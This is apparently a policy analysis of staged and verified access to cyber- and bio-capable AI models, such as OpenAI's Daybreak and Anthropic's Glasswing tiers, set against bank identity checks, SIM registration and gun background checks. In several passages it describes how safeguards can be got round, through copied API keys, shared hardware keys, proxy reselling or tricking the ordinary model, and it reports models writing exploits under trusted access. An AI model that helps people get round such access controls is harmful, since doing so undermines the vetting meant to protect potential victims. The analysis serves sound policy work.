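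The drawback of staged access is that the provider may block too much in its public models. Anthropic deliberately chose conservative safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model, in June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that these safeguards might send some legitimate security work to a different model. Anthropic later relaxed them. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, and expected the safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in its programming tool.

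Advance approval can also give defenders a head start. If a provider expects criminals to have a similar model within months, it can let the people who maintain important software use its own model first. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this **differential access**. It sets out three approaches for increasingly dangerous capabilities: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Even under the strictest approach, the institute would give defenders priority. A signup check doesn't give defenders this head start, because an attacker who passes it gets the new model on the same day as everyone else.

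Advance approval spares professionals many false flags, but the provider still needs a good classifier to recognise what to refuse everyone else. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. If Fable's classifier fails to recognise a request for exploit code, someone who never applied may get an answer. OpenAI relies partly on separate models that only approved customers can select. An attacker without approval can't use those models but can still try to trick the ordinary one.

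### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer blocks on security work. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that was trained to refuse less security work and could examine compiled software for flaws without the source code. To use this model, people had to provide further evidence that they were defenders, beyond an ordinary identity check. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from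 restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses changed with each level of approval. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary service blocked the request and suggested joining the program. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and documented it. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live target. The model with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, then available only in a limited preview, built the attack and broke into a test service. A security tester might need both steps in one afternoon, but running the exploit is much closer to a crime if the tester has lied about having permission.

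OpenAI introduced its current tiers, called Daybreak, in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research and covers authorised attacks on a client's systems.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

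| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes the filters around the model, while the model itself still refuses. In this test, nearly all the access to the most dangerous help comes with Red. OpenAI chose these requests to be difficult, so Blue could still be useful for everyday defence. The test measures only whether a model answers, not whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

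#### Who gets in now

Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. OpenAI says Red is open only to approved businesses and enterprises, apart from a few individuals granted exceptions. In August, OpenAI still offered both tiers to approved individuals. An organisation may have to describe its security work and say which of its accounts will use the models. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

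An individual also needs a paid plan and a **hardware security key**, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. The key must hold a login credential that nobody can copy off it, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than it had announced in August. Organisations follow a separate process.

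The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account remotely. This matters more after approval, because a stolen account then gives the thief abilities they couldn't get by opening a new one. But the account holder can still hand the key to someone else. The rule can also hurt careful users, since anyone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

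Each approval covers only some models. At the end of November, Blue approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol required Red approval. Red also opens GPT-5.6 Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. Even after approval, an administrator has to turn on access for particular users or projects, and the user has to turn it on for the request, so an approved tester's unrelated requests stay under the ordinary safeguards. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user's setting is off by default.

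Some requests remain forbidden at every tier. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. These terms prohibit proxy reselling, but OpenAI has to detect a breach before it can act on one. Its safeguards may still block an approved user's request if it looks offensive or too ambiguous.

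#### When the approval itself fails

After launching Blue, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, withdrew access from the affected individual accounts and emailed the users to ask them to apply again. OpenAI accepted responsibility and apologised, but it judges the new applications under its current requirements and does not guarantee that anyone will regain access. Its notice doesn't give the cause, the date or the number of people affected.

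If the fault let in people who had not properly passed the check, OpenAI was right to remove them, but how long they had access is worrying. If it only spoiled the records of valid checks, legitimate users lost access. Either way, the episode weakens one of the main attractions of advance approval, because an analyst who got permission in order to be ready for an attack could find it gone when the attack came.

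### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has exempted vetted users from classifiers since at least 2025. It reviewed them by hand for their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. In April 2026 it withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public.

Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to its model Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, so it wanted these organisations to fix their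 software first.

In June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Meanwhile it ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it merged the two schemes into a program with three tiers:

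| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
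| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, so they differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, attacks that knock a service offline, and damage to the physical world. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access.

Each tier requires stronger evidence. For Defense Access, individuals must prove their identity, organisations must prove they are registered businesses, and both must describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing company can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference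 from the past 12 months. A freelance tester who works alone can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing.

Meeting these requirements is evidence of the applicant's profession, but it doesn't establish the purpose of a later request. For an in-house team, Anthropic asks for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic itself approves only the team, not each test, so it relies on the organisation to keep that promise.

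Other conditions address what happens after approval. Red Team applicants must confirm that they run background checks and that staff use devices the organisation controls. Anthropic also counts users, and if an organisation using the API exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls back within the limit. A copied API key is the easiest way for an outsider to use somebody else's approval. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will prohibit long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant logins.

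Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program internally without retention. Anthropic is also introducing a way for eligible customers to store the data on cloud infrastructure they control. By default, the customer would carry out any human review. This protects confidential work but weakens one safeguard against a dishonest insider, because the insider's own colleagues would be the first to review a suspicious exchange.

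The US government helps review every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the tier is for a small group of organisations testing safety-critical systems. Officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out. Their involvement also gives the government some influence over who can use a private company's model.

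### Approving a few to serve many

Some applicants don't need direct access to the model. A hospital, for example, may only want to know which of its programs are vulnerable and how to fix them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do that.

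Claude Security works this way. Mythos scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches, and a person has to approve each patch before the company can use it. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit through the product. Security companies may also offer services or restricted products built on the model, but Anthropic approves each one separately and doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

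OpenAI has a similar partner program, with members including Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps access to the model while its clients receive help from the partner's products and staff. Both companies allow intermediaries if they have vetted them and know what the intermediaries sell. The provider has fewer people to vet, but a client has to find an approved partner and probably pay it.

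Cloud companies' checks on their customers don't replace the model provider's. Google and Microsoft, both members of Glasswing, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, but customers who use Claude that way must link their cloud account and apply to Anthropic. OpenAI also requires customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud to get its approval.

### Biology

OpenAI's biology programs are mostly for institutions. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for broader access to the company's general models. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to act for the organisation. The research must also fit the organisation's mission.

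The contract makes the institution responsible for its own people. It must have a way to report misconduct, controls against insiders and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover claims by third parties if somebody uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

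GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences, has a separate application process. OpenAI's *Request access* asks institutions to show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they oversee it well and that they restrict access to people with an approved need. The person applying must then pass a government ID check. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of defences against biological threats, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

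OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Once OpenAI approves them, its models can give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The company had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to US organisations. Life sciences researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't extend to biology, which limits the damage from a mistaken approval. A tester with Red Team Access, for example, meets the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

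In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published a managed access framework for AI tools used in biology that matches the strictness of verification to the risk of the tool. A developer would assess a tool before deciding how much verification to require, and could leave a harmless one open to anyone. This is harder to apply to a general model, which can help with both schoolwork and virus design, so its developer would have to assess separate capabilities instead of the tool as a whole.

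*Know Your Scientist*, by Feldman and colleagues, starts instead with the user and has a research institution vouch for them. A university already knows who works in its laboratories, so it can judge an applicant more easily than an AI company could. But it may know very little about what a researcher does with a model at home.

A provider could combine the two designs, using NTI's principle to decide which capabilities need approval and the method of Feldman and colleagues to decide who receives it. OpenAI's programs already have some of both, because different models have separate applications and institutions answer for their staff. The main difference is that OpenAI makes the final decision itself, whereas Feldman and colleagues would leave much of the vetting to the institution.

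### Who decides who is a defender

Advance approval gives AI companies power over other businesses. If one security firm can use Mythos and its competitor can't, the first may find more flaws and win more customers. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Selective access also lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release publicly, so they have a financial interest in their decisions about access.

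TNW's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes a related criticism that members saw what the model could do before the rest of the business world. Anthropic then let members share their findings so that more people could benefit. Outsiders would learn what members chose to pass on, but would not get direct access to the model.

In April, OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria", such as strong customer checks and identity verification, rather than pick defenders one by one. It said it wanted to automate the process over time, and that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

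Objective rules work well for the lowest level of access. A rule that admits any adult with a valid passport and a hardware key leaves little room for favouritism, and a small company can meet it as easily as a large one. But the more objective a rule is, the less it helps a provider judge why an applicant wants access.

The reply is much weaker at the higher levels, where OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That requires judgement and probably favours companies with many customers. Since OpenAI doesn't explain failed verifications, an applicant has no good way to tell whether it applied its criteria consistently.

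Anthropic's published list for Red Team Access is more specific, and it includes a route for smaller firms that don't have a well-known name. But meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and established companies will find most of them easier to meet. Some discretion may be unavoidable, because if a provider published a complete checklist and approved everyone who satisfied it, an attacker would know exactly which documents to buy or forge. A provider could still give reasons for each refusal, or let an outside body hear appeals.

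### What the programs have shown so far

The best published evidence is about how much useful work approved users do. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical severity. Claims Journal reports that the partners' figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

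Even the lower number is a strong argument for giving capable defenders early access, but it is weaker evidence for vetting them. A larger group might have found more vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability is still dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The figures also can't show whether an approved user kept a discovery secret to use in an attack.

The figures on how many users have been admitted are rough. OpenAI used "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams to describe an expansion under way in April, not to count those it had approved. Axios reported that more than 200 companies and governments had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by June, but that was before the October merger opened Mythos to individuals.

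Neither OpenAI's announcements and help pages for Daybreak nor Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program gives the number of applicants refused or approvals revoked. Without refusal counts, outsiders can't estimate how many legitimate defenders the programs turn away. Revocation counts would be harder to interpret, since a low number could mean that the vetting works or that the provider rarely catches misuse. Counting users removed for misuse separately from those who lost access because of a missing hardware key or a fault in the provider's own system would help.

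## Whether checking everyone at the start reduces misuse: banks, phone cards and real-name rules

The argument for signup checks depends on people misusing a service less once they have given their names, or on the authorities catching more of those who misuse it. AI providers began checking identities too recently to show whether either happens. Banks have checked identities for decades, many phone companies must do so before they activate a SIM card, and South Korea required it of large websites for five years. None of these cases offers good evidence that identifying everyone greatly reduces misuse, but there is better evidence that names help investigators, at least when a crime can be traced to an account.

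### How banks time their checks

A new customer of a US bank must give a name, date of birth, address and identification number before the bank opens an account. The federal rule, published in the eCFR as *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires the bank to verify the customer "within a reasonable time after the account is opened". The bank can inspect a driving licence or passport, or compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database. The checks must give it a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

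This leaves a period in which an unverified person may hold an account. Each bank must decide in advance what the customer can do during that time, when to close the account if verification fails, and when to report the customer to the authorities. An AI provider could copy this by taking a name at signup and withholding exploit code until it had verified the name. But it would have to be stricter than a bank about what it allowed in the meantime, because it can't take back an answer the way a bank can sometimes freeze a suspicious balance.

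A US bank may also rely on another financial institution's check of a customer they share. The other institution must have a federal regulator and must agree by contract to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and will perform the required checks. Welsch suggests that companies building products on a model could verify their own customers. This resembles the bank arrangement, but most of those companies have no regulator inspecting their identity checks.

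The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a copy published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, lists four occasions for checking a customer:

- The customer opens an account or begins another business relationship.
- Someone makes a one-off transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, or certain wire transfers.
- The institution suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.
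- The institution doubts the identity information it already has.

Only the first is a signup check. The others resemble request-time checks because they depend on what the customer does or what the bank later notices.

EU law has also used a €15,000 threshold for one-off transactions. A new regulation lowers it to €10,000 from July 2027 and requires basic identification for one-off cash transactions of €3,000 or more. People can try to split a payment to stay below a threshold, much as Wybitul's attackers split a harmful question, so the law counts linked payments together. Applying the same rule to AI would be harder than adding up payments, because the provider would have to judge whether a dozen mundane questions could together help someone build a weapon.

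Banks also monitor accounts after opening them and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The federal banking agencies and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, warn that an identification program alone is not enough to meet a bank's obligations. Bank rules are therefore a poor precedent for relying only on a check at signup.

### An account that grows with the evidence

Some countries let customers open a bank account with little or no identification and raise the account's limits as customers provide more. Mexico introduced four account levels in 2011. It set the deposit limits in an inflation-linked unit, so the dollar amounts here are approximate 2011 values.

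| Level | What the customer provides | Monthly deposit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No identification | $280 |
| 2 | Name, date of birth and address | $1,100 |
| 3 | Fuller personal details, but no copies of documents | $3,800 |
| 4 | Full details and copies of identity documents | None set by the rules |

A street trader in Mexico City could start with a level 1 card and buy stock with it without giving a name. As sales grew, the trader could give the bank a name, date of birth and address, and deposit about four times as much each month. A regular contract with a restaurant might bring the trader to level 3. To receive larger sums, the trader would have to let the bank copy an identity document. The bank doesn't need to guess the trader's intentions, because the limits on each account restrict how much harm it could do.

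This works because the amount of money is a fair measure of how much laundering an account makes possible, although a criminal could still collect hundreds of anonymous cards. AI providers have no similar measure of potential misuse. One answer about a virus can enable more harm than a million answers about football, so a limit on the number of requests would mostly restrict the wrong people. The nearest equivalent is to require identification for certain models, as OpenAI does, or for certain capabilities.

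According to FATF, banks in Singapore offer restricted accounts to higher-risk customers, such as people who have committed serious financial crimes, so that they can meet their basic banking needs while the bank monitors them more closely. An AI provider could give someone it caught misusing a model a restricted account instead of a permanent ban. It would need to know the person's identity, because otherwise they could open an ordinary account under another name.

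### How much criminal money the system stops

The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, is that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the money that criminals launder through the financial system (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011, *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*). Pietschmann and Walker used US State Department data on 62 countries, 38 of which had seized a combined $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering. They divided this by $1.6 trillion, their best estimate of worldwide laundering in 2009, which they had derived from earlier studies.

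Pietschmann and Walker estimate laundering at $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, so the share seized could be anywhere from 0.13% to 0.26% even if the seizure figure were exact. It probably wasn't, since most countries contributed nothing to it and North America accounted for over 80%. But worldwide seizures would have to be about five times higher to reach even 1%. By comparison, authorities seized more than 20% of illicit opiates and more than 40% of cocaine. Pietschmann and Walker blamed the difference on countries that had not properly implemented the existing rules.

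Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that anti-money laundering policy has less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances, and blamed the policy's design. According to his figures, quoted in the economics blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. His percentage is lower than Pietschmann and Walker's mainly because his estimate of criminal money is nearly twice theirs. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings "cannot be definitive".

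These numbers are weak evidence about the identity check alone, although critics often use them to argue that KYC checks don't work. A seizure requires a bank to notice something odd and report it, an investigator to read the report, and usually a court to approve. If any of these steps fails, the money gets through even if the bank knew who the customer was. The bank may also have done the check carelessly. And if a criminal avoids banks because they ask for identification, nothing is seized, so a successful deterrent looks the same as a failure in these statistics.

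Studies of laundering as a whole avoid some of these problems, but their findings are also discouraging. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviews the research and finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Reuter calls the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" in Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced laundering. Illicit finance is still around 2% to 5% of the world economy.

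It might have been higher without the controls, but there is no comparable world economy without them to test this against. Nazzari and Reuter consider any verdict tentative because the evidence is so poor, according to the Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Research Proceedings on the 6th Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (2025). Bank identity checks would also miss most drug money if, as they suggest, it never needs to pass through a bank because dealers can spend the cash they receive on more drugs.

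### Deterrence and investigation

*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the finance blog Moneyness, defends anti-money-laundering controls as a kind of tax on crime. It draws on a study of six Dutch investigations, from 2003 to 2011, of brokers who smuggled drug money to Colombia. A typical shipment was €300,000 in cash. The brokers exchanged small notes for €500 notes for about 3%, paid a courier another 2% to 3%, and bought plane tickets and specially modified luggage. With the brokers' profits and occasional losses, the total came to 10% to 15% of the money, while a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%.

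This doesn't necessarily contradict Nazzari and Reuter, since controls could raise the cost of laundering without raising it further every year. But six cases can't show how most traffickers move money, and the study the blog relies on calls its explanation for why they chose cash highly speculative. A commenter on the post adds that the fees go to other criminals, so the criminal economy as a whole may lose little.

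The size of this "tax" depends on the next best option. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) quote FATF's observation that criminals tend to move to other methods when governments act against one. For drug traffickers, the alternative may be carrying banknotes across an ocean. For someone who wants help from an AI model, it may be another provider or a free download. If that model is nearly as good, the identity check hardly hinders them. The same check would deter more people if the provider's model could do something no other model can.

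The case that these controls help investigators is stronger. Pietschmann and Walker say the controls' main purpose is to let the authorities follow money to the underlying crime and dismantle the group behind it. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the US system as expensive but credit it with a "pivotal role" in law enforcement. According to the summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), reports from banks and casinos in the US often give investigators of drug trafficking and human smuggling new details or corroborate what they already have.

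More reports don't necessarily produce more convictions, however. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared the number of reports in EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with the average number of convictions over the following three years. At first they found a relationship of roughly this form:

convictions = *A* × reports^*b*, with *b* between 0 and 1

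Here *A* is a constant, and a value of *b* below 1 means that doubling the reports goes with less than double the convictions. The relationship held after controlling for the size of the police force and the shadow economy. But it was no longer statistically significant when Jensen and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general time trend. Reports per person had risen by almost 240% on average between 2006 and 2014, so a common trend could easily have produced the original pattern.

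One explanation is that banks "cry wolf". Jensen and colleagues describe a model by the economist Előd Takáts in which banks that face large fines for missing a suspicious transaction send so many poor reports that the useful ones get lost. Some evidence for this comes from the Netherlands, which had fewer reports but more convictions over a period when the United States had the reverse. Fining AI providers for every dangerous user they fail to report might have the same effect.

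The study counts only convictions for money laundering, so it would miss a report that helped convict someone of drug trafficking. It therefore doesn't refute the US evidence, but it suggests that collecting more information about customers is of little use unless someone has time to act on it.

#### Why money is easier to follow

Investigators can use bank records to trace a payment from a victim or a drug buyer to the account that received it, then follow later transfers to other accounts. Each bank should have the account holder's name. Criminals usually want to spend the money eventually, which gives investigators another chance to catch them.

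A user can memorise a model's answer, close the account and use the answer a year later without sending it to anyone. Someone investigating an attack may have no reason to suspect that a model was involved, let alone know which account to ask about. Unless the attacker leaves a trace, such as an API key in malware code, a lead to the account will probably have to come from the provider's own monitoring or from a suspect's computer, and in the second case the police already have a suspect. A name collected at signup is therefore less useful to an AI provider than to a bank, unless the provider also detects suspicious conversations and keeps them.

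An AI provider has one advantage over a bank because it can read the customer's request. A bank may see only that a customer sent €900 to a chemical supplier, while an AI provider may see what the customer wants to make. This makes monitoring more promising for AI than for banks, but it doesn't make the signup check more effective.

### Compulsory SIM registration

A chatbot account is more like a prepaid phone card than a bank account, because both are cheap and nearly everyone who gets one has an ordinary use for it. Many governments now require people who buy phone cards to register, usually hoping to reduce kidnapping, extortion or terrorism.

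Mexico created a national register of mobile phone users in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later. *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013), published by the mobile operators' trade association, the GSMA, reports that extortion calls recorded each day rose by 40% between 2009 and 2010, and kidnappings rose by 8%. Mexican legislators concluded that the policy had wrongly assumed criminals would use phones registered in their own names. The operators had thousands of sales agents who couldn't always verify what customers told them, and customers had little reason to update their details. The register may also have encouraged criminals to steal phones, because police who traced a stolen phone would find its owner instead of the thief.

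These figures don't show that registration made crime worse. Violence was rising in Mexico for other reasons, and crime might have risen faster without the register. The GSMA also has an interest in the question, since its members pay for much of the work. In 2016 it reported that there was still no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. Such evidence is hard to get partly because governments usually introduce registration across a whole country at once, which leaves researchers without a good comparison group.

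Mexico's failure was partly due to weak identity checks. A provider that compares a passport with a live selfie would collect fewer false names than a shop assistant who writes down whatever the customer says. But this wouldn't stop someone from using another person's properly registered account, as criminals could with a stolen phone.

In another respect, phone companies had an easier task than AI providers. The victim of an extortion call often has the caller's number, so the police know which registration to look up. People harmed by an AI service's user will rarely have anything that identifies the user's account. If phone registration produced no measurable fall in crime even though victims often had the number, an AI provider shouldn't expect much from collecting names alone.

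### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's real-name rule was even closer to a signup check for a general online service. From July 2007, people had to verify their identity before posting on the country's largest websites, usually with their name and national registration number. The rule first covered portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009. Users could still post under a nickname, which hid their identity from other readers but not from the website. A verified chatbot user is in the same position.

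The rule was meant to reduce abuse and defamation. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), by Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti, treated it as a natural experiment, comparing abusive language in comments from before and after the rule and looking separately at infrequent and frequent commenters. According to TechCrunch's 2012 account of the study, swearing and similar behaviour fell by as much as 30% overall. The rule had the most effect on people who had posted only one or two comments, while the heaviest commenters hardly changed their behaviour.

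This is the best evidence in any of these cases that identification changes behaviour. The rule's effect is still hard to separate from everything else that changed at the time, because the rule applied to all the largest sites at once. The Korean communications regulator used a different measure and found a much smaller effect. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of all comments in 2007, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year.

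The check also created a new risk of data theft. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of roughly 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted national registration numbers, which are much harder to replace than passwords.

In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule as a violation of free speech. It found that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign websites, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. It also considered the risk of leaks and that the rule discouraged people from expressing opinions. Google had already avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube. Users could still upload and comment by changing their country setting.

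An abusive comment is public and often impulsive. Its author can imagine the victim going to the police, so having their own name on file is an obvious threat. A request to a chatbot is private, and someone planning an attack has more time to find another person's account or a different model. If the Korean results carry over to chatbots, a signup check would probably discourage casual misuse, such as asking for help harassing a former partner, more than the planned attacks that providers fear most.

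## Whether a licence in advance beats a check at the sale: US firearms law

US firearms law allows a direct comparison of two timings because states have different rules. With banks, phone cards and Korean websites, governments usually imposed one rule on everybody. Some states check a buyer at each sale, which resembles a request-time check. Others require a permit before the buyer goes to the shop, which resembles advance approval, and a few do both. The product is the same everywhere, researchers can count the deaths, and states have changed their laws in different years. Neither system checks people who never try to get a gun, so the comparison doesn't help us judge signup checks.

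The division between states is untidy. Davis, Karberg and colleagues (2025), in *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021*, a US Justice Department statistical report, describe four methods:

- In an **instant check**, the seller sends the buyer's details to an agency, which answers immediately or as soon as it can.
- For a **purchase permit**, an agency checks the buyer first and issues a document that the buyer must show the seller.
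- An **exempt carry permit** also lets its holder skip the check at the sale, for up to five years.
- Under **other approval**, the seller sends the details and the agency has a fixed time to answer.

A state can use one method for handguns and another for rifles.

### At the counter

At a licensed dealer, the seller and the buyer each complete part of Form 4473, and the buyer shows proof of identity. The dealer then contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which the FBI runs, or a state agency with access to it. According to Giffords, a gun-control advocacy group, federal law gives dealers no way to confirm that the buyer's identity document is genuine. Researchers have suggested linking dealers to state motor vehicle databases so they can check driving licences.

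The system searches three databases for the buyer's name and description, according to the Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022* (2024). One lists people whom government agencies have reported as barred from receiving guns. Another covers warrants and protection orders, and the third holds arrests, charges and case outcomes. The dealer never sees these records and receives only an answer of "proceed", "denied" or "delayed".

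A "delayed" answer means somebody has to investigate a possible match. If three business days pass without a denial, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale anyway, although some states forbid it. In 2015 a man bought a gun this way and murdered nine worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. He should have failed the check because of his drug use, but the FBI hadn't finished it in time.

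A check covers only one transaction, and it expires. In an example from the ATF, the federal firearms bureau, a buyer gets a "proceed" on 15 May but doesn't collect the gun until 22 June, so the dealer has to run a new check.

According to the FBI's latest figures, reported by Giffords, more than 90% of checks in 2025 produced an answer within minutes, and about 4% took longer than three business days. The FBI denied about 100,000 sales. It also referred at least 2,232 buyers to the ATF, which tries to recover guns that dealers have sold to people who are later found to be barred.

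The number of barred buyers who got guns this way is probably much higher. In 2024 the FBI recorded no final result for almost 71% of the checks that ran past three days, so nobody knows how many of those buyers were barred. Delayed checks are also riskier than average. In 2022, they were more than four times as likely to involve a barred buyer. Delaware now makes dealers wait up to 25 days for an answer, while Colorado and several other states allow no sale until the check clears.

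The system also stops people it shouldn't. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), people challenged 22,615 denials in 2023 and had won 28% of those challenges by the end of the year. The most common reason for a successful challenge was that fingerprints showed the record belonged to somebody else. A search by name also returns records of people with similar names, and the buyer then has to prove the mistake.

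People barred from buying a gun are rarely prosecuted for trying. The ATF sent 9,009 of the 2023 cases to its field offices, and by the end of the year these had led to 14 indictments and five convictions. Punishment is too unlikely to deter many people, so the check works mainly by blocking the sale.

### Comparing homicide rates

Federal law requires only licensed dealers to run background checks. A private owner can usually sell a gun without one, unless state law requires it. Giffords counts 18 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require a check for every sale. Supporters of these "universal" checks expected them to reduce shootings by covering private sales.

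Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, tested them against permits using data on 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Over that period, 12 states had universal checks without permits and seven required a permit for every firearm. His model has roughly this form:

ln(*homicide rate*) = *β*₁*B* + *β*₂*P* + controls + state effect + year effect + error

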